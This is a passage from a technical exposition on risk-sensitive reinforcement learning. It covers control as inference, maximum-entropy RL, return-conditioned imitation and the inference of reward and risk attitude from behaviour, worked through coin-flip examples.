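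Ma and Yu estimated the distribution of the shop's return when it always refills the shelf and γ is 0.95, assuming that the return is roughly normal. They measured the largest gap between the estimated cumulative distribution and a simulated one. The gap was 0.145 with the averaged reward and 0.012 with their remedy. The shop's numbers imply a standard deviation of about 12 for the true return and about 7 for the averaged one. They attribute the smaller variance to the loss of variation among rewards from the same state. This explanation doesn't hold in general, as the example of the two offsetting payments shows, because averaging also removes any correlation between a reward and what follows it.

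One remedy is to enlarge the state so that it records a complete transition: the old state, the action, the reward and the next state. The agent collects the recorded reward one step late, when it acts from the new state, so dividing the reward by γ restores its original weight in the return. A few additional states with no reward serve as starting points.

In the coin problem, an agent that flips moves to a state that records a payoff of 11 or to one that records a payoff of 0. Each state has a fixed reward, so averaging over the next state no longer changes the reward. Ma and Yu prove that every policy in the original process has a counterpart in the new one with the same distribution of returns. The two policies therefore score the same under every criterion that depends only on that distribution.

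Enlarging the process can add many states. One with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 possible rewards could need about 400,000 states after enlargement. The enlarged process also allows new policies, because the agent can now observe its last reward. It can therefore offset an early draw, as in the earlier mean-variance example, even if the original state hid that draw. A designer who wants to optimise over the original policies must allow only policies that ignore the extra information.

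Enlarging the state only ensures that a risk-sensitive algorithm receives rewards with the right distribution. It doesn't by itself make an agent risk-averse, because ordinary Q-learning on the new states still learns expected returns.

### Reward models fitted by squared error

Designers often train an agent on a reward model, a function fitted to observed rewards, instead of on the rewards themselves. Suppose the model sees only the state and action, and the designer fits it by minimising the squared error. For a prediction y, the expected squared error is

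E[(r − y)²] = Var(r) + (E[r] − y)²

which is smallest when y is the mean reward. After enough data, the model predicts 5.5 for the flip, and an agent with λ = 0.1 that trains on the model's predictions will gamble.

A model that also takes the next state as input can predict 11 after a win and 0 after a loss, but it still averages any randomness in the reward that the next state doesn't explain. Skalse and colleagues describe averaging over random rewards as similar to redistribution, and note that it is acceptable in most applications because they use expected return. They say the distribution may matter in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, and leave to future work which changes are acceptable there.

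A designer can instead fit the whole distribution of rewards and draw a reward from it at each step. The model must then draw the reward and the next state together. If it draws them separately, the two offsetting payments, one of 11 and the other of 0, could add up to 0 or 22, although the true total is always 11.

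## Risk-seeking in control as inference and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

An agent can become risk-seeking even if nobody gave it a risk-seeking objective. This happens when a designer infers which action the agent probably took, given that it succeeded, instead of finding the action with the highest expected return. Some successes are due to luck, so this inference credits actions for luck that the agent cannot reproduce.

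### Success as an observation

Control as inference turns planning into a probability calculation. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the best-known account. He adds a yes-or-no variable O, called "optimality", to each step of a decision process. With a temperature τ, its probability is

P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/τ)

A reward of 0 makes the step certain to be optimal, and a reward of −τ gives it a 37% chance. Positive rewards would give probabilities above 1, but the designer can avoid this by subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward. The subtraction is harmless if the process always lasts the same number of steps, as it does in Levine's derivation.

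Suppose the agent's prior policy chooses actions uniformly at random. If we condition on O = 1 at every step, Bayes' rule makes the new probability of each trajectory proportional to its prior probability times exp(G/τ). The agent's new policy is the probability of each action given the current state and O = 1 from the current step onward.

This gives a sensible policy in a deterministic environment but a risk-seeking one in a random environment. In the deterministic case, Levine shows that the policy maximises the expected return plus τ times the entropy of the agent's choices, the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and of soft actor-critic.

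### The exact backup

Write B(s, a) for the probability that every step from now on is optimal if the agent takes action a in state s, and B(s) for the same probability before it has chosen an action. The current step must be optimal and so must all later ones, so

B(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/τ) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · B(s′)

Now define Q(s, a) = τ log B(s, a) and V(s) = τ log B(s). Taking logarithms gives

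Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + τ log E[exp(V(s′)/τ)]

The second term is the entropic criterion with λ = −1/τ, so the agent is risk-seeking about which state it reaches. For the coin flip between 11 and 0, which has a mean of 5.5, the formula gives 10.31 at τ = 1 and 6.94 at τ = 10. Levine warns that such an agent may take extreme risks as long as there is some chance of a high reward.

The rule also distorts discounting. Levine represents a discount γ as a probability 1 − γ that the process ends at each step. If the next state is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, a risk-neutral agent values it at 9. At τ = 1, the exact backup gives log(0.9e¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 9.89, so the discount almost disappears.

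### Chance treated as choice

Conditioning on optimality changes the probabilities of the agent's actions, but it also changes the probabilities of what the environment does:

P(s′ | s, a, optimal from now on) = P(s′ | s, a) · exp(V(s′)/τ) / E[exp(V(s′)/τ)]

This is the helpful player from the section on exponential utility, who raised the coin's probability of paying 11 to about 75% at λ = −0.1, which corresponds to τ = 10. At τ = 1, the player raises it to 99.998%. Levine likewise describes the agent as assuming that it has some control over the dynamics.

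This is a correct inference about the past. If we learn that a gambler went home rich, we should conclude that the coin probably landed in their favor. The mistake is to plan as if the next coin will also land in their favor.

Compare the coin flip with a free choice between 11 and 0. The value of the free choice is the log of an average over two actions instead of two outcomes:

V = τ log[½ exp(11/τ) + ½]

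At τ = 1 this is again 10.31. The value is reasonable here because the agent can choose the 11, and the formula deducts only about 0.69 for departing from a random choice. Exact inference gives a coin flip the same value because it treats the coin's outcome as another choice the agent can make.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

The repair is to let inference change the policy but not the environment. In variational inference, one approximates a complicated distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. Levine chooses the family of trajectory distributions that an agent can actually produce:

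q(trajectory) = P(s₁) · Π π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Only the policy π is free. By Jensen's inequality, every such policy satisfies

τ log P(optimal throughout) ≥ E[G] + τ · E[total entropy of the agent's choices] − constant

The dynamics appear in both the true model and q, so they cancel. The constant comes from the random policy we started with. The best policy under this bound maximises expected return plus an entropy bonus, as in the deterministic case.

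We can solve the problem backwards. In each state the agent maximises the mean of Q(s, a) plus τ times its entropy, where Q now includes the ordinary mean of the next state's value. The solution is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ), with the sum over actions

π(a | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/τ)

The coin flip is again worth 5.5 at every temperature. If flipping is the agent's only option, then at τ = 1 the left side of the bound is 10.31 and the right side is 5.5. No policy can close this gap of 4.81, because it is the divergence between the coin's real odds and its odds conditioned on optimality.

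Brian Ziebart's 2010 maximum causal entropy framework leads to the same objective. It measures how random each action is given only what has happened so far, and excludes the environment's randomness.

Variational inference alone does not remove the risk-seeking bias. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) points out that an approximation that also lets the dynamics change still tilts them towards next states of high value. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the same bias in planners that condition on reaching a goal. It uses a different remedy, adding an entropy term that turns the objective into expected reward.

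Exact and repaired inference differ most when a gamble has a small chance of a large reward. Suppose the choice is between a certain reward of 5 and a 1% chance of a reward of 11, which has a mean of 0.11.

| Temperature τ | Exact value of the coin flip | Exact value of the long shot | Exact agent takes the long shot | Repaired agent takes the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.93 | 10.54 | almost always | almost never |
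| 1 | 10.31 | 6.40 | 80% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 6.94 | 0.20 | 38% | 38% |
| 100 | 5.65 | 0.12 | 49% | 49% |

As the temperature τ falls towards 0, the repaired agent approaches the standard optimal policy, while the exact agent judges each action by its best possible outcome. The exact agent becomes risk-neutral only at high τ, where its choices are nearly random.

### What remains after the repair

The repaired agent still computes V(s) with a log of a sum of exponentials. Apart from a constant, this is the entropic criterion with λ = −1/τ, applied to the value of an action picked uniformly at random. If the actions are worth 5 and 5.5 and τ is 1, their plain average is 5.25 and their entropic average is 5.28. As before, the agent takes the better action 62% of the time instead of 50%. The optimism is therefore about the agent's own choice of action, which it controls, and its estimate of what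 the environment will do is unbiased.

The constant can still matter. Levine uses a sum instead of an average, which adds τ log n to the value of a state with n actions. At τ = 1, a state with ten identical actions, each worth 5, has a value of 7.30, more than a state with a single action worth 6. The agent then gives up reward to keep more actions available. Using the average removes this preference.

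### What problem the entropy bonus solves

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, doubt that the inference story justifies the entropy bonus. If the aim is to make optimality as likely as possible, the agent should maximise E[exp(G/τ)], which is a coherent objective but a risk-seeking one. Researchers avoid this by maximising the lower bound, and in Eysenbach and Levine's view the need for such a restriction suggests that the likelihood was never what anybody wanted. (They approximate the risk-seeking objective at τ = 1 by the mean plus the variance of the return. It should be the mean plus half the variance, and it approximates the logarithm of the expectation.)

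They are also unconvinced by the usual practical arguments for an entropy bonus. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce random policies without one. Many papers train a random policy for exploration and then evaluate its deterministic version, which suggests that the random policy was not the goal.

Maximum-entropy agents solve some problems exactly. In one, the agent has to match a hidden target trajectory and repeats the task until it succeeds. If p is its belief about the target and π(x) is its probability of producing trajectory x, the expected number of attempts is E[1/π(x)], with x drawn from p. The π that minimizes this number is proportional to the square root of p, and a maximum-entropy agent at τ = 1 produces it if its reward is ½ log p.

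For example, suppose a cookie has an 80% chance of being in the left jar and a 20% chance of being in the right jar. The best fixed policy looks left two-thirds of the time and needs 0.8/(2/3) + 0.2/(1/3) = 1.8 attempts on average. A policy that always looks left would never find a cookie in the right jar. An agent that remembers its failures would look left and then right, and would need only 1.2 attempts on average. The result therefore explains why randomness helps an agent that cannot remember earlier attempts. It also assumes that some policy can produce the required distribution of trajectories, which may be impossible in some environments.

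Eysenbach and Levine also prove that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is equivalent to a game against an adversary who chooses the reward. In each state, the adversary can pick any distribution q over actions and add −τ log q(a | s) to the reward. The average of this added term under the agent's policy is smallest when q equals the policy, where it equals τ times the policy's entropy. An agent with an entropy bonus therefore optimizes for the worst reward in this set. The entropy term is optimistic when read as an average over the agent's own choices and cautious when read as protection against a changed reward. Neither reading involves an attitude to the environment's randomness.

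### Seeking out ignorance

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, raise a different objection, which the repair does not address. A learning agent is uncertain about the environment itself, and it should value actions that reduce this uncertainty. The usual inference framework starts by replacing each unknown reward with its mean, which discards this uncertainty.

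In their example, the agent chooses among 100 actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and 98 always give 0.999. The remaining action always gives 2 or always gives −2, and the agent considers these equally likely. Trying it once reveals which, so an agent with many rounds ahead should try it at once. Soft Q-learning, which applies the repaired equations to estimated rewards, values the unknown action at its mean reward of 0. At τ = 0.2, it tries this action about once in 14,600 rounds.

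O'Donoghue and colleagues measure each method's regret, which is its expected total shortfall compared with an agent that knew the rewards from the start. The lowest possible regret is 1.5. Thompson sampling, which draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts optimally for it, has a regret of 2. Soft Q-learning's regret grows at least linearly with the number of actions.

Their fix is to take the exponential before averaging over the agent's beliefs. The unknown action is then worth

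τ log[½ exp(2/τ) + ½ exp(−2/τ)]

which is 1.86 at τ = 0.2. The agent now picks it 43% of the time. The resulting algorithm, K-learning, has a regret of at most 2.2 on this problem.

K-learning is deliberately risk-seeking and uses the same formula that gave the wrong answer for the coin, but it seeks uncertainty that comes from the agent's ignorance rather than from random outcomes. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) explains the difference with a biased coin. The more often we flip it, the better we know its bias, but each flip stays as random as before. An agent that seeks uncertainty about the bias will therefore behave like a risk-neutral agent once it has learned the bias, while an agent that seeks the randomness of the flips will keep gambling.

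In practice, K-learning adds a bonus of σ²/(2τn) to the reward for each state and action, where n counts the agent's past visits and σ is a constant. This is the risk-seeking premium for a normally distributed belief with variance σ²/n. The algorithm then takes an ordinary mean over next states. Apart from logarithmic factors, O'Donoghue bounds its average regret by L^(3/2)·√(SAT), for episodes of L steps, S states, A actions and T steps in total. This is within a factor of L of the known lower bound, though he cautions that the two bounds rest on different assumptions. (He also writes that exponential utility becomes risk-neutral as τ approaches 0. By his own formula, this happens as τ grows without limit.)

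The DeepSea problem tests exploration over many steps. The agent falls through an N × N grid, moving left or right at each row. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only large reward is in the bottom right corner, so an agent that moves at random reaches it on average once in 2^N episodes. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' experiments, K-learning and Thompson sampling worked on large grids, but soft Q-learning did not. The same was true when small neural networks replaced the tables of values. They add that inference-based algorithms can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck, which helps to explain why these algorithms are popular.

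The later *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) keeps the deliberate risk-seeking but builds it into policy optimisation, choosing τ to minimise regret. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) warns that even correct probabilities of optimality can mislead an agent that uses them separately in each state, because its choices at different steps may not belong to the same plan.

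### Asking for a high return

Some agents learn from recorded data by imitation. The Decision Transformer, from 2021, learns to predict the next action in a recorded trajectory, given the situation and the return that followed. To use it, the designer specifies a high return, and the agent takes the actions that usually preceded one.

Conditioning on a high return is a form of conditioning on success and has the same flaw. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of trajectories from a safe action that always returns 5 and a risky action that returns 11 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. Every trajectory that returned 11 came from the risky action, so an agent conditioned on a return of 11 always takes that action. Its average return is 0.11, compared with 5 for the safe action.

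*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions, each of which makes up a third of the data. One action always returns 1. A second returns 1 half the time but has a mean return of −2.5. A third of the trajectories that returned 1 therefore used the second action. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 imitates these trajectories, so its average return is ⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 ≈ −0.17. More data would not help, because this calculation already assumes unlimited data.

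They prove that an imitating agent can reliably reach a target only if conditioning on that target leaves the probabilities of the next states unchanged, given the past states and actions. A return usually fails this condition because it depends partly on luck in the environment, but an expected return can meet it.

Their fix, ESPER, first clusters the recorded trajectories. Training rewards a clustering that helps predict the agent's actions and penalises one that helps predict the next state, so the clusters reflect behaviour instead of luck. ESPER then labels each trajectory with the average return of its cluster and trains the imitating agent on these labels. In the coin problem, with an ideal clustering, ESPER would label every flip 5.5 and every sure payment 5, so an agent asked for a return of 5.5 would flip the coin.

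Paster and colleagues tested this on the gambling problem, on Connect Four against an opponent who sometimes leaves a column open by chance, and on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. The best possible average return is 1 in each. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the third method in the table, learns values from recorded data instead of imitating.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
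|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result for the Decision Transformer is doubtful because, according to the paper's text, the agent could not exceed 0.2. ESPER scores higher either way. In 2048, increasing the data twentyfold to five million steps did not improve the Decision Transformer. The experiments are small, with three training runs per method. ESPER also depends on a good model of the environment and on adversarial training, which can be unstable. Yang and Schuurmans (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, also separate the agent's actions from the environment's randomness, and report significantly better results than the Decision Transformer in highly random environments.

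Earlier tests had not revealed the problem because the standard benchmarks (simulated robots and Atari games) are nearly deterministic. In such environments, actions that once led to a high return will usually lead to it again.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) offers another diagnosis, a mismatch between what counts as success and what the designer cares about, and finds that conditioning is safe when the two agree. In the coin problem, suppose we count each trajectory as a success with probability G/11. The sure 5 then succeeds 45% of the time and the flip 50%. If the data contain both equally often, an agent that imitates the successes flips 52% of the time, so its mean return rises only from 5.25 to 5.26. The paper identifies this excessive caution as the remaining weakness when actions have little influence on success.

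The two accounts are compatible. In the gambling problem, conditioning on a return of exactly 1 ignores the size of the losses, so the action most likely to succeed does not have the highest expected return, and the agent does worse than if it took the safe action. In 2048, the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, so the expected return equals the probability of winning. The Decision Transformer's result there may have been weak partly because one round of imitation improves little on the players in the data.

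### Upper expectiles

Methods that learn values from recorded data can absorb luck too. They need the value of the best action in each state, but estimates for actions that never appear in the data are unreliable. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) therefore estimates the best recorded action with an upper expectile. The expectile of X at level k is the number m for which

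k · E[(X − m)₊] = (1 − k) · E[(m − X)₊]

At k = ½ this is the mean, and as k approaches 1 it approaches the highest possible value.

The simplest version would fit an upper expectile to each observed reward plus the estimated value of what followed. These targets vary with the agent's next action, but also with randomness in the environment. At k = 0.9, the coin flip would be valued at 9.9. At k = 0.99, a 1% chance of 11 would be valued at 5.5, more than the sure 5.

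Implicit Q-learning avoids this by fitting Q(s, a) with ordinary squared error, which averages over next states, and then fitting V(s) as an upper expectile of Q(s, a) over the recorded actions only. With equal data on both options, the flip has a Q-value of 5.5 and the sure payment 5, so V is 5.45 at k = 0.9. As in the variational repair, the method is optimistic about the agent's actions but takes a plain mean over the environment. The paper proves that V approaches the best value that the recorded actions allow as k approaches 1.

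The experiments give only indirect support for this division. In a small maze where a quarter of moves went to a random place, the learned values closely matched the optimal ones, although 99 of the 100 recorded trajectories were random. On six harder maze tasks, implicit Q-learning scored 378 in total, against 304 for CQL and 112 for the Decision Transformer. The paper attributes this advantage to the method's ability to combine parts of different trajectories. These comparisons do not include the simple version, whose value estimates are raised by lucky transitions.

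## Inferring reward and risk attitude together from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains an agent's behaviour. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to score, and scientists have used it to study animals. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by observing optimal policies.

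The inference needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent chooses actions given its reward. Skalse and Abate list three common models. The agent may be exactly optimal, it may choose actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their optimal values, or it may maximise expected return plus an entropy bonus. In all three, the agent is indifferent to the spread of the return.

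Even with unlimited data, several rewards usually fit an agent's behaviour equally well, which Skalse and colleagues call partial identifiability. In the extreme case, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. If the observer also doesn't know the agent's attitude to risk, more combinations of reward and risk attitude fit the same behaviour.

### Four explanations of one refusal

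Suppose an observer sees an agent take the sure 5 over the coin flip for 11 or 0. Every agent in the table would make this choice, but they differ in three further choices.

| Agent | Sure 11 or sure 10.5 | Flip for 1.1 or 0, or a sure 0.5 | Flip that wins 11 on the coin's other side, or a sure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, but values the 11 at only 9 | 10.5 | flip | sure 5 |
| Entropic, λ = 0.1 | 11 | flip | sure 5 |
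| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 11 | sure 0.5 | sure 5 |
| Risk-neutral, but thinks the first side has a 40% chance | 11 | sure 0.5 | flip |

The three extra choices distinguish these four agents, but they are still consistent with a range of parameter values. The original refusal fits any λ above about 0.033 and any α below about 0.917.

### Scale, risk aversion and noise

No number of observed choices can determine the scale of an entropic agent's reward. As the section on rescaling showed, an agent with reward R and risk aversion λ behaves exactly like one with reward cR and risk aversion λ/c. The scale is only a choice of unit, so it causes no problem if the observer keeps the inferred reward and λ together, but comparing the λ of two people is misleading if their rewards are on different scales.

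If the agent makes random errors, there is a third unknown, the noise level τ. Suppose the agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(certainty equivalent/τ). Then R, λ and τ produce the same behaviour as cR, λ/c and cτ for any c > 0. With λ = 0.1 and τ = 1, the agent takes the sure 5 about 72% of the time. With rewards ten times larger, λ = 0.01 and τ = 10, it takes the sure option equally often.

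An onlooker who knows the rewards cannot explain this 72% by noise alone, because the flip has the higher mean and a noisy risk-neutral agent would choose it more than half the time at any temperature. But if the onlooker doesn't know the reward for winning and assumes risk neutrality and τ = 1, they will conclude that this reward is about 8.1.

### Why CVaR is easier to tell apart

CVaR has no such trade-off between scale and risk, because α has no unit. If the onlooker knows the returns, it can find α by lowering the sure payment until the agent is indifferent between that payment and the flip. If that payment is y > 0, then α = 5.5/(11 − y). An agent with α at or below 0.5 values the flip at 0, so measuring its α requires gambles with a smaller chance of losing.

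Choices can even reveal α when the rewards are unknown. Give the worst of three outcomes a reward of 0, the best a reward of 1 and the middle one an unknown reward u. First, find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome for sure and a gamble that gives the worst outcome with probability p and the best otherwise. For a CVaR agent,

p = α(1 − u)

With α = 0.9 and u = 5/11, p is 49.1%. A risk-neutral agent with u = 0.509 would give the same answer, so this question cannot distinguish the two agents.

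Now replace the sure middle outcome with a gamble that gives the worst outcome with probability q and the middle one otherwise. As long as p and q are below α, the answer becomes

p = α(1 − u) + uq

The slope in q is u, so two answers determine both u and α. At q = 80%, the CVaR agent is indifferent at p = 85.5% and the risk-neutral agent at 89.8%.

This works because CVaR violates independence. An agent with exponential utility satisfies independence, so it makes the same single decisions as a risk-neutral agent whose rewards equal those utilities. To separate its reward from its utility, the observer needs to see choices in which rewards add up over time.

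### Shares of time measure reward, probabilities measure utility

The following derivation combines the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2, which concerns rewards with a fixed discount. Suppose first that the agent ranks sure trajectories by their return. Theorem 2 implies that this ranking determines the return up to an additive constant and a positive factor. For example, if the agent is indifferent between getting 5 at every step and getting a sure sequence of 11s and 0s in which the 11s make up 45% of the total discounted weight, then the middle reward lies 45% of the way from the lowest to the highest.

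An observer can then offer the agent gambles between whole trajectories. For example, the agent might choose between a reward of 5 at every step and a gamble that gives 11 at every step with probability p and 0 at every step otherwise. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent at p = 45%, the same number as before. An agent with exponential utility, with λ = 0.1 and returns measured as average reward per step, is indifferent at 59%. The difference is due to its attitude to risk. Repeating this with other returns determines the whole utility function, up to a positive affine change. Only the zero and unit of the return itself remain undetermined.

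The assumptions are strong:

- The onlooker knows the discount, which is fixed and at least ½.
- The agent has a Markov reward, and it ranks all trajectories without error, including ones that the environment cannot produce.
- It cares about nothing except the return, prefers more of it, and satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Real data rarely come close to this. Andersen and colleagues' Danish experiment did something similar for two dates, and it also needed choices about both timing and gambles.

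In a deterministic environment, an observer cannot learn an agent's risk attitude from demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that all strictly increasing utilities of the return then share the same optimal policies. Randomness alone is not always enough either. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) point out in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* that if every gamble in a single decision has the same two possible outcomes, every agent they consider minimises the probability of the worse one, so an observer needs at least three outcomes to learn anything about risk attitude.

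### What goes wrong when the onlooker assumes risk neutrality

As noted in the first section, an onlooker who assumes risk neutrality will conclude from the refused flip that the top prize of 11 is worth at most 10, twice the sure 5. If the onlooker also takes a sure 10.5 at face value, they will wrongly predict that the agent will choose it over a sure 11.

The onlooker could respond by lowering its estimate for the 10.5 as well. In single decisions this always works if the agent maximises expected utility, because the inferred rewards are then its utilities. The error returns when rewards are added together. For the agent with λ = 0.1, the inferred rewards are 0.393 for a payment of 5 and 0.667 for a payment of 11. The onlooker therefore values two payments of 5 at 0.787 and predicts that the agent will choose them over a single 11. But the agent's utility applies to the total, so it prefers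 11 to 10, and the onlooker's mistake about risk has made it mispredict a choice that involves no risk.

The misread reward works if the onlooker only wants to imitate the agent when faced with the same coin, because it makes the sure 5 optimal, but it fails if the onlooker wants to know what the agent values or how it will act in other situations.

Skalse and Abate give a test for which errors in a behavioural model are tolerable. A learner that relies on the model still infers a reward equivalent to the agent's true one exactly when the agent behaves as the model predicts for some equivalent reward. Rewards can be counted as equivalent when they have the same optimal policies, for example. A risk-neutral model of the risk-averse agent fails this test in the coin example, because a risk-neutral agent would take the flip under every reward that keeps the flip optimal.

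A wrong temperature passes a similar test. Cao and colleagues show that the rewards that explain a policy π with an entropy bonus are exactly

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·v(s′)

where v can be any function of states. An onlooker who assumes twice the true temperature doubles the first term. The inferred reward is then twice the true one plus potential shaping, averaged over next states, so it still ranks all policies correctly by expected return. For inferring reward, an error about noise can thus be much less serious than an error about risk.

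*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology in 2021. They found that wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrank as the models improved.

A learner that infers both the reward and the behavioural model from one stream of behaviour needs a way to rule out absurd pairs of the two, because an agent that maximises R makes the same choices as one that minimises −R. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough, and that some degenerate pairs always remain.

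Another response is to accept the ambiguity and prepare for the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the answer that minimises the largest possible error over all rewards that fit the data. Suppose the risk-neutral onlooker must estimate how much better the top prize is than the sure 5. It believes the prize is worth between 0 and 10, so the difference lies between −5 and 5. The robust answer is 0, with an error of at most 5. But the true difference is 6, so the error is 6. The guarantee fails because the assumption of risk neutrality excluded the true reward.

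### Learning from demonstrations

Cheng and colleagues credit Majumdar and colleagues with starting risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning in 2017. According to Lazzati and Metelli, that work models the demonstrator with a coherent risk measure, a class that includes CVaR. It covers single decisions and sequences of decisions, with known or unknown rewards, but its environments are simpler than ordinary decision processes because the same random event affects every state and action at a given stage. Singh and colleagues extended the method to nested risk in 2018.

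Ratliff and Mazumdar (2020) worked with ordinary decision processes and modelled the demonstrator with prospect theory. Their algorithm follows a gradient to reduce the mismatch between the model and the observed behaviour. It assumes the demonstrator's choice probabilities depend only on the current state.

Lazzati and Metelli object to this last assumption. In their example, a person who has already collected €1,000 may accept a gamble that a person with nothing would refuse, as with the square-root utility described earlier. They therefore model the demonstrator as maximising the expected utility of the total return. They assume the reward is known and infer the utility function from demonstrations.

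To test the model, 15 members of the researchers' laboratory were asked what they would do in a five-step problem with monetary rewards, for each state, step and amount already collected. The answers of 10 participants depended on the amount already collected. This counts against both expected return and exponential utility of the total, which predict no such dependence. Agents that follow a CVaR or mean-variance plan also respond to past reward, so the result does not single out expected utility. The sample was also small, and the choices were hypothetical.

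Even when the reward is known, many utilities can explain the same behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli fix the utility's scale by its value at the lowest and highest returns. In the coin example, where the agent chooses between a certain 5 and a fair flip for 11 or 0, we can use U(0) = 0 and U(11) = 11. Refusing the flip then shows only that U(5) is at least 5.5. This fits both a mildly cautious agent with U(5) = 5.6 and an extremely cautious one with U(5) = 10, but if the chance of winning rose to 60%, the first would flip and the second would still refuse. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities that explain behaviour equally well in one environment may have no optimal policy in common after a change in either the probabilities or the rewards.

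Demonstrations from several environments narrow the range of utilities that fit an agent's behaviour. If the observer sees every optimal deterministic policy for every possible reward and set of transition probabilities, only one utility fits. This result requires at least three states, two actions and two steps. Identifying the utility this way is possible only in principle, because nobody can observe an agent in infinitely many environments.

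For finite data, Lazzati and Metelli offer two algorithms. CATY-UL tests a proposed utility. It calculates how much expected utility the demonstrated policy gives up compared with the best policy, adds up these losses across environments, and accepts the proposal if the total is small. TRACTOR-UL searches for a utility that fits:

1. Start with a guess, and find the best policy for it in each environment.
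2. Compare the returns of these policies with the demonstrator's returns.
3. Lower the utility of returns that the computed policies reach more often than the demonstrator, and raise the utility of those they reach less often.
4. Adjust the result so that it never decreases and never rises too steeply, then repeat.

On one participant's data, the algorithm converged fastest with a very large step size of 100. Lazzati and Metelli explain this by the large number of utilities that fit a single environment. So fast convergence here is a sign that the data were uninformative. With several environments, the best step size could be much smaller, and the search needed more iterations.

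### Designing the questions

An observer who can choose the environment does not have to wait for informative behaviour. Cheng and colleagues consider an automated financial adviser that asks a client to choose between gambles. The adviser starts with a finite list of candidates, each combining a cost for every outcome with a risk measure built from CVaRs at different levels. After each answer, it calculates the regret under each candidate, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one by that candidate's standard. It then gives each candidate a weight proportional to exp(−k × total regret), where k controls how fast the adviser learns.

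They prove that some question distinguishes any two candidates, and that even random questions eventually put all the weight on the true candidate. This holds even when the costs are unknown, for the reason given above for CVaR. The theorem would be false for exponential utility, which looks like risk neutrality in single decisions.

In the main simulation, the list had 36 candidates, made from three cost functions, four tail levels and three weights on the plain mean. Each question offered two gambles over three outcomes. Over 25 runs, it took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the simulated client with random questions. It was much faster with questions chosen so that the two leading candidates differed as much as possible. Raising k also speeds up learning, but the adviser may settle on the wrong candidate.

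A second set of simulations used long-running decision processes with nested risk, where the adviser also had to learn the discount factor. Learning was slower, but designed questions again worked better than random ones.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a simulated client whose tail level, 0.24, was not among the 21 candidate levels, which were evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9. With designed questions, the adviser settled on what the researchers call the closest candidate, but with random questions it never decided. The candidates are 0.04 apart, so 0.24 lies exactly halfway between two of them, which may partly explain the indecision. All the simulated clients answered without error, whereas human clients make mistakes and would not sit through thousands of questions. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the value of good question design than of how well the method would work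 with people.

### Risks the agent cannot control

Cao and colleagues prove that observing a noisy but risk-neutral agent with a known temperature under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine its reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an easily checked condition on the rank of a matrix. They also find that no number of demonstrators is enough if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else. A reward for good weather then never affects a risk-neutral agent's choices, so it cannot be inferred from them.

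Risk aversion can remove this obstacle. Suppose sun and rain are equally likely, and the agent receives 11 in sun and 0 in rain whatever it does. It can also take a side bet that pays 5 in rain and loses 5 in sun. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent to the bet. An entropic agent with λ = 0.1 accepts it, because it raises the certainty equivalent from 4.06 to 5.49. If the agent preferred rain, it would want the opposite bet. Hedging therefore shows which outcomes an agent considers bad, even when it has no influence over them.

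### What pairwise comparisons reveal

Many reward models are trained on comparisons. A rater sees two trajectories and says which is better, and a common model (named after Bradley, Terry and Luce) assumes that

log[P(first preferred)/P(second preferred)] = G₁ − G₂

Comparisons without noise give only an order. For trajectories with many steps, a complete order can determine the return up to an affine change, under the assumptions listed earlier. If the model instead gives each complete outcome a single score, that score is not constrained to be a sum of rewards over steps, so any increasing transformation of the scores fits equally well.

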